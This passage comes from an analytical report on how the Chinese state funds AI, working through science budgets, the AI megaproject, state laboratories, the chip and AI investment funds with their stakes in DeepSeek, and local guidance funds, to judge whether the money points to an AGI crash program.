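China's Ministry of Finance has continued to publish totals. Its *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) lists 426.4 billion yuan, about $62 billion, in planned central government spending on science and technology for 2026. This is 10 percent more than the central government spent in 2025, and the planned increase has been the same for three years running, according to Trivium China's *Science budget to rise 10% for third year* (2026). Actual increases can be smaller. In 2025 the central government spent 387.7 billion yuan, which was 7.1 percent more than in 2024 but 2.6 percent less than budgeted.

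Local governments spend about twice as much as the central government. Liu reports in *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元* that all levels of government spent 1.206 trillion yuan on science and technology in 2025, up 4.8 percent. China Banking News had earlier reported a planned 1.24 trillion yuan, which it attributed to the 2025 budget report. The plan was about 3 percent higher than actual spending. MERICS says that the ministry does not publish national spending targets by category, so actual spending is the safer figure to use. That figure already includes the central government's share, so adding the central figure to it would count that money twice.

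These totals are good evidence of what the state has cared about over many years. *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (Wang, 2026) reports that central science spending was 107.7 billion yuan in 2008, or 8 percent of the central government's own expenditure. By 2025 it had more than tripled, but so had much other central spending, and its share was 9 percent. MERICS finds that science spending across all levels of government rose by 27 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 20 percent for spending as a whole and almost 50 percent for defence. Spending on industry and resource extraction rose by 78 percent in the five years to 2024.

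The science budget shows no sudden jump up to 2025, which is mild evidence against an AGI crash program funded through that budget. MERICS thinks, reasonably, that science has moved up the list of priorities in 2026. The ministry plans to raise basic research spending by 16.3 percent even though interest payments take almost a fifth of the central government's own spending, so the government is probably serious about science. But the extra money is for all of science, and the ministry's budget report mentions AI among many other technologies. One sentence promises support for "embodied" AI (AI in robots and other machines), 6G, integrated circuits, aviation and biomedicine, without giving an amount for any of them.

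China's central government plans to spend 38.7 billion yuan more on science in 2026 than in 2025. Even if all of that went to AI, it would be less than a third of what Alibaba has said it will spend each year on cloud and AI hardware, by China Banking News's figures. A state program on the scale of a leading AI company would therefore have to take money from other sciences or from outside the science budget.

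Plenty of money lies outside the central science budget. The ministry plans to issue 800 billion yuan of very long-term treasury bonds in 2026 for "major national strategies" and security in key areas. That is nearly twice the central science budget, and the government records it in a separate budget for government funds. The same amount supported more than 1,400 projects in 2025, so it was hardly concentrated on one goal, but with this much money recorded elsewhere, a flat science budget can't rule out a large program. Science spending also omits the servers that companies buy for themselves, and the budget report gives national defence as a single figure of 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025, without separating out military AI.

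The science fund of the research foundation at the centre of the 2018 estimates has also grown, to 41.86 billion yuan for 2026, up about 6 percent on the year before (CGTN, 2026). AI's share of the foundation's grants has probably risen, since Acharya and Arnold found that its AI funding roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018. If the share were now 10 percent, the foundation would be spending about $600 million a year on AI. This would matter a great deal to university researchers but would be small compared with the cost of training frontier models.

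Carrying CSET's national estimate forward is riskier. Total science spending was 45 percent higher in 2025 than in 2018. If nothing else had changed, the civilian estimate would now be about $2.5 to $8 billion. If AI's share of research had also doubled, it would be about $5 to $16 billion. The doubling is an assumption, but not an extreme one after ChatGPT's release. CSET's conclusion that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research was well supported for 2018, but it is not a finding about 2026.

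### A megaproject and a call for AGI

A few programs have AI in their names, so an outsider can try to trace how their money was spent. The best known is China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence megaproject. Megaprojects are China's largest state research efforts, and earlier ones contributed to an airliner, a crewed space station and a robotic lunar lander, so the label suggests something like a crash program.

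The 2018 call for proposals offered 870 million yuan ($126 million by Acharya and Arnold's conversion) for up to 39 projects, an average of about $3.2 million each. Megaproject grants are meant to last three to five years, so a typical team could expect around a million dollars a year or less from the central government, though applicants often had to find matching funds. The 16 research tasks included new kinds of neural network, causal reasoning, decisions in games with hidden information, and standards for AI chips. Universities and government institutes led all but two of the projects.

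The Chinese government named 33 winning institutions but did not publish what each received. If they received equal amounts, the Herfindahl index would be about 0.03, indicating very low concentration. ChinaTalk puts spending on the megaproject at about $300 million and describes it as a way of funding dozens of small projects rather than a giant computing cluster. This is stronger evidence than most budget figures because it covers recipients as well as amounts. When Chinese leaders first designed a national AI program, they chose something close to an ordinary research competition. But they made that choice four years before ChatGPT, so it is weaker evidence of what they would choose today.

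A later program used the term AGI itself. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, called for the development of 通用人工智能, the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then made it a focus of a new funding round. According to ChinaTalk, the projects were supposed to set up data centres by 2025 with 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. By then, American companies were building clusters of about 100,000. The funding round also covered humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse.

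The details of this call suggest that the ministry was not racing to build AGI, although an analyst who searched only for budget items with AGI in their name might conclude otherwise. A ministry that expected AGI soon and had orders to get there first would be unlikely to ask for clusters a hundredth the size of its rivals' and to give AGI the same prominence as the metaverse. The 1,024 may have been a minimum for a demonstration, in which case the winners could have built something larger. The call also doesn't rule out a secret program, which would have no reason to recruit openly. Still, the call is a useful sign of how one important ministry understood the Politburo's phrase.

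### The state-backed laboratories

If the state were concentrating research money on AGI, its own AI laboratories would be likely recipients. The main candidates are Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two institutes in Beijing, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Some of their leaders have close ties to the top leadership. ChinaTalk reports that Gao Wen, who heads Peng Cheng, once briefed Xi Jinping on AI and wrote in the party's main newspaper in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. An analyst would learn more from a few years of these laboratories' accounts than from the whole national science budget.

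City governments publish accounts for the departments that fund research, but these tend to group spending too broadly to show how much goes to AI or to a particular laboratory. Shanghai Municipal Government's *2025年科技创新计划专项资金分配结果* divides 4.54 billion yuan of science funds among nine purposes. The largest is 1.59 billion yuan for "key core technologies". Another 832 million yuan goes to "new-type R&D institutions", which are research bodies with more freedom than traditional state institutes. This category may include money for Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the table names no laboratory and has no line for AI.

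Even if the laboratory received all 832 million yuan, it would have about $120 million for the year, roughly what the megaproject's 2018 call offered to dozens of teams. But its budget could be larger. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *上海市科学技术委员会（本级）2025年度决算* reports that the commission received 9.4 billion yuan from the general budget in 2025, about twice the sum in the table. The laboratory could also receive money from another department, a district or the central government.

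Shenzhen's city budget totals also don't show whether Peng Cheng Laboratory's funding is flat or has jumped. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *2026年深圳市科技创新局部门预算* lists building up major national, provincial and city research institutions among the bureau's duties, and these institutions could include the laboratory. A search found no separate budget for the laboratory, though one may well exist.

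The less conspicuous parts of these documents are the most promising places to look. Shenzhen's budget has a section on the goals of its most important projects, and the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *2025年度部门决算（公开）* has sections on procurement and spending performance. A large grant to one laboratory could appear there by name even when the summary tables include it under a general heading. Comparing these sections over several years would be slow, but it would directly test whether funding is concentrated.

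## National chip and AI investment funds

National investment funds hold much of the state's money outside the science budget. A fund would be a convenient way for Beijing to invest tens of billions of yuan in one AI laboratory, because central ministries set up the largest funds and a fund can buy shares without holding an open competition.

### The Big Fund's three phases

The Big Fund has raised money for the chip industry three times. Its first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, chiefly from the Ministry of Finance and China Development Bank, according to Wang. It bought stakes across the supply chain, including in SMIC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, the memory-chip maker YMTC, and chipmakers' suppliers such as NAURA and Piotech. The second phase raised 204.1 billion yuan in 2019. The third raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, slightly more than the first two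 combined, and Wang says its purpose was to increase production of AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

Wang links phase two to China's "AlphaGo moment", when a Google program's victories at the board game Go drew Chinese attention to AI, and phase three to ChatGPT. The link is plausible for phase three. But the phases came five years apart each time, so an analyst in 2019 could have predicted another one in 2024 without foreseeing ChatGPT.

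The growth in size is more informative. Phase two was 47 percent larger than phase one, and phase three was 69 percent larger than phase two. If something pushed phase three above the earlier trend, American sanctions are at least as plausible a cause as AGI. Lim (2024), in *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*, reports that Washington put SMIC on a trade blacklist in December 2020 and YMTC on one two years later. Lim also describes the results of the first two phases as mixed. Corruption investigations included the head of the fund, but SMIC surprised American officials by making an advanced chip for a Huawei phone released in August 2023.

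A factory that makes advanced phone chips can usually make AI chips too, so a stake in SMIC can't show whether the state cared more about phone chips or AI chips. An order reserving SMIC's AI chips for one laboratory would be much better evidence.

### How a chip fund came to finance an AI fund

Phase three's most direct contribution to AI is the 60 billion yuan it committed to the National AI Fund in January 2025. Phase three is the fund's sole limited partner, and the remaining 60 million yuan of the fund's capital presumably came from the partner that runs it.

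The ministries could launch an AI fund without looking for new investors because phase three of the chip fund had already raised its capital in May 2024. They set aside about 17 percent of that capital for AI, which phase three could no longer spend on chip factories, and left the rest in the chip fund.

Wang points out that the launch came days after the United States tightened its chip export controls. A partnership of this size takes longer than a few days to arrange, so those controls probably didn't prompt it, though earlier ones may have. The fund's stated targets were early-stage companies across the AI supply chain, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars, which is a broad range for a fund cited as evidence of a race to AGI.

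### What the National AI Fund has bought

In October 2026, 财新网 listed the fund's three disclosed direct investments. The fund had put 0.98 billion yuan into DeepSeek and paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 percent of Kling AI, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou. It had also joined a funding round that valued Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, at 35 billion dollars. Two days later, 战投观察 counted about 16 investments.

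The counts are compatible because 财新网 listed only the well-publicised deals, all with developers of large models, while 战投观察 combined press reports with the company register, which showed ten of the fund's holdings. The longer list from 战投观察 includes 8.95 percent of the security company Chaitin, 3.81 percent of the robot maker Deep Robotics, 0.80 percent of the speech-technology company iFlytek, and a stake in Galbot, which makes humanoid robots.

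Registry notices in the press support this method for individual companies. *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that the fund became a shareholder in the chip designer Aijie Kexin in July, when the company's registered capital rose from about 5.28 million to 5.41 million yuan. If the fund took all the new shares, it owns about 2.4 percent. *国家人工智能产业基金等入股识渊科技* (天天在线新财经, 2026) reports that the fund also bought into Shiyuan Technology in Shenzhen in November, after the 战投观察 count.

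The register is a poor guide to prices, however, because it records the nominal value of shares. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) reports that the fund's second purchase added 32,237 yuan to DeepSeek's registered capital, though the fund had reportedly paid about a billion. For a smaller company, whose funding rounds attract no press coverage, an outsider may learn the fund's percentage stake but not what it paid.

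The amount the fund invested in Moonshot is also missing. 财新网 says the fund took part in the round, while 战投观察 says it led. DeepSeek's first round and Kling account for about 2.4 billion of the 5.4 billion yuan that 战投观察 found. If that total includes Moonshot, the fund invested at most the remaining 3 billion yuan in it, roughly an eighth of a round that exceeded 3.5 billion dollars, and that would leave nothing for the other holdings. If the total excludes Moonshot, the fund has invested more than 5.4 billion yuan. An official list of holdings would settle this.

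Although the fund is meant to invest at an early stage, its largest known purchases have been in companies that were already expensive. The Kling price values the whole business at about 123 billion yuan. Until DeepSeek's second round, the fund had also put more disclosed money into Kling than into DeepSeek. Jiang reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors the company was interested only in making models more intelligent. A fund looking for promising AI businesses might well favour a video generator over DeepSeek, but a fund with orders to reach AGI first would have little reason to do so.

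### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek offers the best test of what a state stake means, because two large funding rounds in 2026 left an unusually full record.

| | First round (June) | Second round (autumn) |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Company's value afterwards | about 350 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| Paid by the National AI Fund | about 0.98 billion yuan | about 1 billion yuan |
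| Share of the round from state investors | 2% | about 27% |
| National AI Fund's stake afterwards | 0.28% | 0.39% |

The first purchase used 1.6 percent of the National AI Fund's capital. Reported values for DeepSeek at the time differ. 陈's *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (2026) relays about 338 billion yuan, while a source told Jiang it was 400 billion. 财新网's figure of 350 billion best fits the registered stake, which 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) also gives as 0.28 percent.

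The register also suggests that the fund did not overpay in the second round. The fund paid about 31,000 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, and the other investors paid about 30,400 on average, a difference that rounding in the press reports could explain. The second purchase therefore seems to have contained no more subsidy than the first. The fund's two purchases cost about 2 billion yuan and were worth about 2.4 billion at the second round's valuation.

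The National AI Fund supplied only a small part of the state money in that round. The 27 percent share held by state-linked investors, a figure 智东西 takes from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, comes to about 28.5 billion yuan. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) gives the shares of the 31 outside partners. Based on those shares, China Mobile and CITIC Securities each put in about 8 billion yuan, a fund with ties to the insurer China Life about 5 billion, and China Telecom about 3 billion. The amounts from all the state-linked partners add up to almost the same total as The Information's percentage implies.

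This is better evidence of state support for one laboratory than anything in the research budgets. In the first round, nearly all the state money came from the National AI Fund. A few months later, state investors bought shares worth nearly half of that fund's capital. An AGI crash program could produce such a jump in state investment, and analysts should take it seriously.

A commercial boom could also produce it. Tencent and the battery maker CATL each invested 10 billion yuan, more than any state investor, and nearly three quarters of the round came from investors outside the state. DeepSeek also had reason to seek more money. 智东西 reports that the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of fundraising, and that DeepSeek doubled the size of the round over the same period. 杨 found that many industrial companies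 invested because they wanted to work with DeepSeek, and that a large share of investors were partly motivated by a wish to support Chinese models.

The state companies also got no say in DeepSeek's decisions. 郑 reports that the second round kept the first round's non-voting partnership structure. According to 杨, investors who asked for better terms were mostly told that the terms were not negotiable, and at least one state investor declined to invest because of the structure. These terms are some evidence that Beijing was not using the companies to take charge of DeepSeek.

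### Whether a small stake can carry control

The National AI Fund got special terms. 陈 reports that it invested directly, kept its votes, and avoided a five-year ban on selling that bound the other outside investors in the first round. Those investors received financial information and a right to join later rounds. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) adds that they got no board seats, but warns that nobody has officially confirmed the terms. None of these accounts mentions a board seat or a veto for the fund.

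The size of a state stake in a Chinese company can understate the state's influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with one of its three board seats. Investors call such a holding a "golden share" because the contract gives it powers that its size would not. The National AI Fund's exemptions might likewise be part of a larger agreement with DeepSeek whose other terms are not public.

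The fund's 0.39 percent stake can't give it control through ordinary votes. Under China's Company Law, the most important decisions in a company like DeepSeek need two thirds of the votes, so a shareholder must have more than a third to block one. Liang owns 25.6 percent directly, and three partnerships hold the rest. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that Liang owns 99 percent of the company that runs the partnership created for the second round, and that his direct and indirect holdings still total about 67 percent after that round.

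That leaves a private contract. A state-appointed director would normally appear in the company register, but a veto might not. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and a prospectus should describe any special shareholder rights. If it shows that the fund can approve research plans or decide how DeepSeek uses its chips, the case for state direction will be much stronger. A veto over a sale to foreigners would be weaker evidence, since many governments want that power over important technology companies.

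A right to block decisions also doesn't let a director direct research. A director could use it to stop a product launch, but not to make a laboratory train a particular model or hand its chips to a rival. It also seems odd that an investor planning to steer DeepSeek for years would want the exemption from the selling ban. The exemption makes the purchase easier to reverse, and so weaker evidence of commitment.

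The fund had enough money to buy a larger stake, since its 60 billion yuan would have covered the whole first round. Jiang reports that people had expected the Big Fund to lead that round, but Liang put in about 20 billion yuan instead and kept control. Perhaps the state wanted only a small stake, or perhaps Liang refused to sell it a larger one. Neither fits well with a centrally directed program, in which a founder's wishes should not have decided the matter. Beijing might still have concluded that leaving Liang alone was the quickest way to AGI, but then it would be supporting a private effort, not running a crash program.

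The Chinese state can influence DeepSeek without owning any of it, through licences, access to chips and pressure on its staff. This is the strongest reason to doubt that shareholdings reveal control. Beijing could use the same powers if it wanted DeepSeek, Moonshot and iFlytek to divide up research or pool their computing power. Owning a small stake in each might make this easier to arrange, but an instruction to cooperate would be better evidence of state control.

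The small stakes make more sense as endorsement and investment. After the National AI Fund bought into DeepSeek, managers at other state companies could invest with less fear of criticism, which may be one reason the state's share of the next round was so much larger. Direct ownership also gives the fund a legal right to inspect DeepSeek's accounts, which is valuable when, as 杨 reports, investors could obtain little information about the company. Buying at the market price with freedom to sell is what an investor does when it wants a share of the gains.

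### Two older funds for comparison

The National AI Fund looks less unusual compared with two other national investors. The China Internet Investment Fund began under the internet regulator and the Ministry of Finance, and China Mobile runs its own fund. The figures below come from 战投观察's October 2026 count, except for the yearly rates, which are calculated from that count.

| | China Internet Investment Fund | China Mobile's fund | National AI Fund |
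|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2017 | 2022 | January 2025 |
| Capital | 30.1 billion yuan paid in, 100 billion planned | 26 billion yuan | 60.06 billion yuan registered |
| Companies | 100 | 58 | about 16 |
| AI companies | at least 36 | about 43, including quantum computing and robotics | about 16 |
| New companies per year | about 10 | about 12 to 15 | about 9 |
| Stock-market listings | 36 | at least 2 | none |

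战投观察 calls the National AI Fund the slowest of the three. That is fair if one compares its visible spending with its registered capital of 60 billion yuan, but it has added companies almost as quickly as the internet fund.

The older funds have spread their AI money widely. The internet fund's 36 AI companies include 13 that make computing chips, nine in robotics and only six that develop large models. China Mobile's fund has backed nine quantum-computing firms that together cover nearly every main technical approach. In April 2025, China Mobile presented 21 of its fund's companies as an AI "fleet", with six working on computing power, four on models and 11 on applications. Investors make choices like these when they want to develop a whole industry and don't know which technology will win.

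One company, the humanoid robot maker Galbot, appears in all three portfolios. If three national investors had orders to support the same AGI effort, their common holding would more likely be a laboratory training frontier models. Some researchers think general intelligence requires a body, so Galbot has some relevance to AGI, but robots are also a long-standing aim of Chinese industrial policy.

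Past returns give the state another reason to invest. The internet fund led a 600 million yuan round for the speech-technology company Unisound in 2018 and waited seven years for its listing. It bought into the robot maker Unitree in 2022 and twice added to its stake. When Unitree listed in 2026, its shares rose as much as 629 percent on the first day. Gains like that could make officials want shares in DeepSeek whatever they think about AGI.

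### The national venture capital guidance fund

The Ministry of Finance and China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, launched an even larger fund less than a year after the National AI Fund. The national venture capital guidance fund has 100 billion yuan and, according to Wang, is meant to attract a trillion yuan of regional and private capital over its life. AI is one of several priorities, alongside chips, quantum technology and biopharmaceuticals, and its sub-funds have signed more than 25 deals in these and other fields.

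The trillion yuan depends on other investors adding money at each of the fund's three levels. The three regional funds together have a registered capital of between 90 and 141 billion yuan. Even 141 billion would have to grow about sevenfold to reach a trillion as it passed through the smaller funds and into companies. Other investors could supply that money by joining the smaller funds or buying shares alongside them, but they have not promised it yet. An analyst who treated the trillion as state spending on AI would be counting future private money, most of it probably for other industries.

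The fund's design is more informative than its target. Private managers choose the companies, which helps the state find young firms that ministry officials would never hear of. This would be a poor way to build one very large computing cluster, because many managers with separate investors would each have to choose the same laboratory. Beijing created the fund after ChatGPT's release and DeepSeek's first worldwide success, when the case for concentrating money on frontier models was already familiar, yet it left most of the choices to people outside the central government.

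## Local government guidance funds

Provinces, cities and urban districts run nearly all of China's guidance funds, and many of these funds now invest in AI. The amounts they announce add up to a very large total. But the money passes through several intermediaries before it reaches a company, and local officials usually want it to bring business to their own area.

### From a city's budget to a company

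A guidance fund starts with public money. *福建省省级政府投资基金管理办法* (Fujian finance department, 2025) lists three sources: the general budget, the separate budget for government funds, and the budget for income from state-owned companies. The department can pay the money in directly or have a state-owned company do so on its behalf.

The government usually contributes 20 to 30 percent of a guidance fund's target size, according to Luong's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024), so a city that wants a 1-billion-yuan fund for AI start-ups might contribute 250 million yuan. Some cities contribute more. For example, the Xiamen city government's *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (2025) allows a public share of up to 70 percent in funds for young technology companies.

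The fund's manager must raise the other 750 million yuan. Chinese officials call this money "social capital", a term that covers state-owned companies and state banks as well as private investors. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (杨, 2025) reports that wholly or partly state-owned institutions accounted for over 80 percent of the capital committed to China's private equity and venture capital industry as of mid-2024. Much of the outside money that a guidance fund attracts may therefore come from other parts of the state.

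The city also sets a reinvestment quota, usually as a multiple of its own contribution. If it contributes 250 million yuan and sets a ratio of 1.5, the fund's manager must bring 375 million yuan of investment to the city, more than a third of the fund. A start-up can help meet the quota by opening a factory or moving its head office to the city.

Official rules and practice differ on who chooses the companies. Under Fujian's rules, government departments should generally stay out of investment decisions and should not name projects. But *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical fund in which a government agency is the managing partner and can veto investments.

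### How 20 years becomes three to five

Officials describe guidance funds as "patient capital", and on paper the funds can wait 15 to 20 years for a return. Wang, who interviewed Chinese investors and start-up employees in 2026, found that companies often have only three to five years to produce one.

Local officials change posts every three to five years, so they favour investments that will show progress before their next review, and use reinvestment quotas to secure it. Private managers are also in a hurry, because Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones and stock-market listings have become harder to obtain. Buyback clauses add to the pressure. The Supreme People's Court has issued guidance that investors must use these clauses within six months of a missed target, which gives each investor a reason to claim before the others do. Some founders who could not pay for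 the buybacks have ended up on a national blacklist of debtors.

Three to five years may be long enough for an AGI effort, since some AI developers expect AGI within that time, but the company must also meet commercial targets. A laboratory that spent everything on training a larger model could miss its revenue target and have to repay its investors. It would avoid that risk by opening a local sales office and selling software to factories instead. DeepSeek avoided such pressure because investors were competing to fund it, but a start-up that depends on one city has much less bargaining power.

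### Where the money went up to 2023

Beraja and colleagues followed government money through these layers from 2000 to 2023. They took lists of funds and deals from two commercial databases, Zero2IPO and CVSource, and matched them to Tianyancha, which has registration records for more than 80 million Chinese businesses. Because 73 percent of the money went through intermediate funds, they traced shareholdings down through as many as four layers until they reached a company that sold goods or services. Their data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies, and link more than 90 percent of the money to particular companies.

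The study is best known for finding that government funds invested $912 billion, of which 23 percent went to AI. Both numbers need care.

SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by a Stanford research centre, says that the 23 percent went to 1.4 million AI-related firms, but also that the researchers identified over 9,000 AI firms. According to the full paper, Beraja and colleagues found about 1.4 million companies by searching the registration records for AI keywords, but government funds had invested in only 9,623 of them, or about one in 145.

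Even 9,623 is a generous count of AI companies. The paper searched for keywords including "automation", "robotics" and "big data" in each company's description of the business it may conduct, which Chinese companies often write broadly. In 2026 the industry ministry counted just over 6,600 AI companies in all of China. The paper's 23 percent is therefore closer to the share for digital technology and automation than to the share for companies that develop AI models, let alone AGI.

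The paper's introduction says that government funds invested $912 billion, but its data section calls this amount the funds' "total capital". The second description is probably right. At the exchange rate Wang uses, $912 billion is about 6.6 trillion yuan, close to the 6.44 trillion yuan that investors had committed to a similar set of funds by the end of 2024. If so, the paper's comparison with annual American spending on industrial policy overstates Chinese spending, because it treats committed capital as money spent.

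The paper gives a separate total of $184 billion for AI. That is less than 23 percent of $912 billion, or about $210 billion, perhaps because the percentage covers only the money the researchers could trace to companies. Even if all $184 billion had been invested in a single decade, it would average about $18 billion a year. The average per company is $19 million over the whole period.

The most useful part of the study for judging intent is its comparison between state and private investors.

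| | Government funds | Private funds |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the companies they backed | 21% | 20% |
| AI's share of their deals | 24% | 22% |
| AI's share of the money | 23% | 21% |
| Location | Spread across the country, with a larger presence in poorer provinces | Mostly in the richer coastal regions |
| AI companies' software output before investment | Lower | About three times as high |

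Government funds favoured AI hardly more than private investors did. If the state had given AI special priority by 2023, its funds should have invested a noticeably larger share of their money in it. But the data end soon after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether priorities changed afterwards.

The state differed more in the companies it chose. Government money often went to poorer provinces and to companies that had produced little software. City funds supplied more of the money in those provinces. This fits industrial policy much better than a race to AGI, which would favour the strongest laboratories wherever they were.

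These weaker companies may not have wasted the money. Their software output had grown by around 500 percent by the end of 2023. The output of privately backed companies grew more slowly but was still larger in total. Fast growth is easier from a low base, and a count of software products is a poor measure of their quality. In a later summary of the study, Beraja and colleagues say that more evidence is needed to judge whether the returns justify the spending.

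Of the 9,623 AI companies in the study, 4,115 had both government and private investors, and the government invested first in about 71 percent of these. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in a company directly than when it had invested through another fund. The effect was greater for companies with little software, about which investors had less other information. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors treat the government's choice as useful information. This is plausible, although government funds might also simply invest earlier in a company's life.

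The 4,115 companies with both kinds of investor made up 52 percent of the government funds' portfolio and 27 percent of the private funds'. In another misreading, City AM's *Why doesn't the UK government run its own venture capital funds* gave these figures as AI's shares of the two portfolios, which made the state look far more devoted to AI than private investors. AI's actual shares, shown in the table, are 23 and 21 percent.

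### How large the funds are

Published totals for guidance funds run from 4.5 trillion to more than 12 trillion yuan. They cover different dates and measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Date | Amount (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Target capital | End of 2023 | 12.19 trillion |
| Target capital without infrastructure partnerships, 2,023 funds | End of 2024 | 10.39 trillion |
| Committed capital, all 2,178 funds | End of 2024 | 7.7 trillion |
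| Committed capital without infrastructure partnerships, 2,023 funds | End of 2024 | 6.44 trillion |
| Capital under management, over 2,000 government funds | June 2024 | about 4.5 trillion |

The first and last figures come from 杨, and the others from Wang. The infrastructure partnerships pay for projects such as roads and water systems, so the 6.44 trillion yuan is the best of these figures for studying technology policy. That sum is 62 percent of the corresponding target, covers every industry and accumulated over two decades.

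A total also depends on which funds count as the government's. *重庆市国有投资基金管理暂行办法* (Chongqing city government, 2026) distinguishes government funds, which use budget money, from funds that state-owned companies set up with their own money. Leaving out the second kind understates the state's reach, but including it may count investments made only for profit.

### Tianjin's 100 billion yuan

In May 2018 the northern port city of Tianjin announced plans for AI funds worth 100 billion yuan ($15.7 billion), which became one of the most quoted figures about Chinese AI. Xinhua's *Tianjin to set up 100-billion-yuan AI funds* (2018) reported the plan, along with another 10 billion yuan for intelligent manufacturing. The data-centre company Chayora reposted an article, *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*, whose headline said the fund dwarfed the European Union's plan to spend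 $1.78 billion.

Comparisons like this can mislead readers into treating the fund as a year's public spending. According to the same article, Tianjin intended to raise the money from financial institutions and companies in China and abroad. China Money Network's *Tianjin Sets Up $15.7B Fund-Of-Funds To Boost AI And Smart Industry* (2018) adds that it would be a fund of funds, so the money would have to pass through other funds before reaching companies. If Tianjin had reached its target, supplied a quarter of the money itself and invested evenly over ten years, the city would have spent 2.5 billion yuan (about $390 million) a year, a fortieth of the headline figure.

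There seems to be no public record of how much the fund raised or invested. *Tianjin to host World Intelligence Congress in May* (Tian, 2018) reported, a month before the announcement, that the city already had a 30-billion-yuan special fund for AI and manufacturing, which the larger plan may have included. *Tianjin makes great efforts in developing AI industry* (Xinhua, 2020) credited the city's annual AI congresses with 200 cooperation agreements worth 261 billion yuan. Those agreements were also promises, and they don't show what the fund itself invested.

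Tianjin's recent funds are much smaller than the 100 billion yuan planned in 2018. In December 2025, a development zone in the city announced a 1.2 billion yuan fund with AI as one of three target industries (TEDA, 2025). *Tianjin Nankai District Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Innovation Industry Fund established* (taibo.cn, 2026) reports a district AI fund of 1 billion yuan. An analyst should not count any of the 100 billion without evidence that money was raised, although the smaller funds do not prove that the 2018 plan failed.

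Four months after Tianjin announced a 100 billion yuan AI fund, Shanghai announced one of about the same size (Xinhua, *Shanghai to set up multi-billion-dollar fund to develop AI*, 2018). The two cities are unlikely to have reached the same figure by separately working out what they needed, so it was probably as much a display of enthusiasm as a budget.

### Local AI funds in 2026

Most of the AI funds that cities have announced recently are around a hundredth of that size, and their stated aims are mostly local.

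| Place | Announced size (yuan) | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | 20 billion | AI models for particular industries |
| Shenyang | 1 billion | AI in robots and manufacturing |
| Wuhan | 1 billion | Humanoid robots, sensors and chips |

姚 reports that Shenyang's fund, which appeared in September, will build on the city's strengths in machinery, biomedicine and cars. A few months earlier, 姚's *北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金* (2026) described Wuhan's fund as the first city-level AI fund there. Hubei province's humanoid-robot fund supplied part of its money. CSET also found a test in Wuhan of general AI that learns through contact with the physical world, so this fund may be more relevant to AGI than most. But it has only 1 billion yuan, which would buy less than 0.2 percent of DeepSeek at that company's latest valuation.

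Guangzhou's larger total again depends on outside money. Song (2026), in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, says the city hopes its own "small investment" will attract "large capital" from the private sector. Nine city-owned companies and a district government set up Beijing's biggest new fund in 姚's June list, at 22 billion yuan. It is meant to invest in advanced industries, reform of state companies and new technology generally, rather than AI specifically.

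Shanghai publishes more about how it divides its money. In 2024 it launched a group of parent funds worth 100 billion yuan for chips, biomedicine, AI and industries of the future, according to the Shanghai state assets commission's newsletter *上海国资* (2024). The Shanghai government reported in *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) that the funds for the first three industries had invested about 41 billion yuan by January 2026. That month the city chose 17 more sub-funds and planned to put 4.71 billion yuan into them. It planned 1.57 billion for six AI sub-funds, slightly less than the 1.74 billion for biomedicine.

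With money from other investors, the six AI sub-funds should reach about 9 billion yuan. They had identified 44 possible investments in Shanghai, ranging from foundation models to robots and consumer devices. Shanghai spread the money across six managers and dozens of projects, whereas a city that wanted to build AGI quickly could have given it all to one of its model developers.

Hangzhou's investment in 01.AI shows what a city may want in return. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded the company to develop large AI models. In October 2026, state-backed investors from Hangzhou and its Linping district agreed to invest hundreds of millions of yuan. In return, 01.AI agreed to move its headquarters to Linping and build a centre there to help businesses adopt AI. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reports that the company had closed its public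 model service in September and now adapts models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers for business customers. Recording the deal only as state money for a well-known model developer would miss that the company was moving away from frontier models when the city invested.

### Beijing's rules against duplication

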